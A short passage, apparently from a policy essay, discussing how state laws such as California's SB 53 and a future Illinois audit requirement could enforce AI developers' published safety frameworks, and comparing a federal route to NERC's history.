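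State law could help enforce some of the standards developers set for themselves, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that it follows SAFA's testing standard and then skipped a test, the state could seek a penalty. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would also have to check for such a breach. A developer could still avoid this commitment by openly rewriting its framework.

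Only a new law could make SAFA's standards binding on developers that never mention SAFA in their frameworks. NERC's history suggests that Congress can pass such a law fairly quickly when a private body has the standards ready, but Congress acted 37 years after NERC's founding, and only after the largest blackout in North American history.
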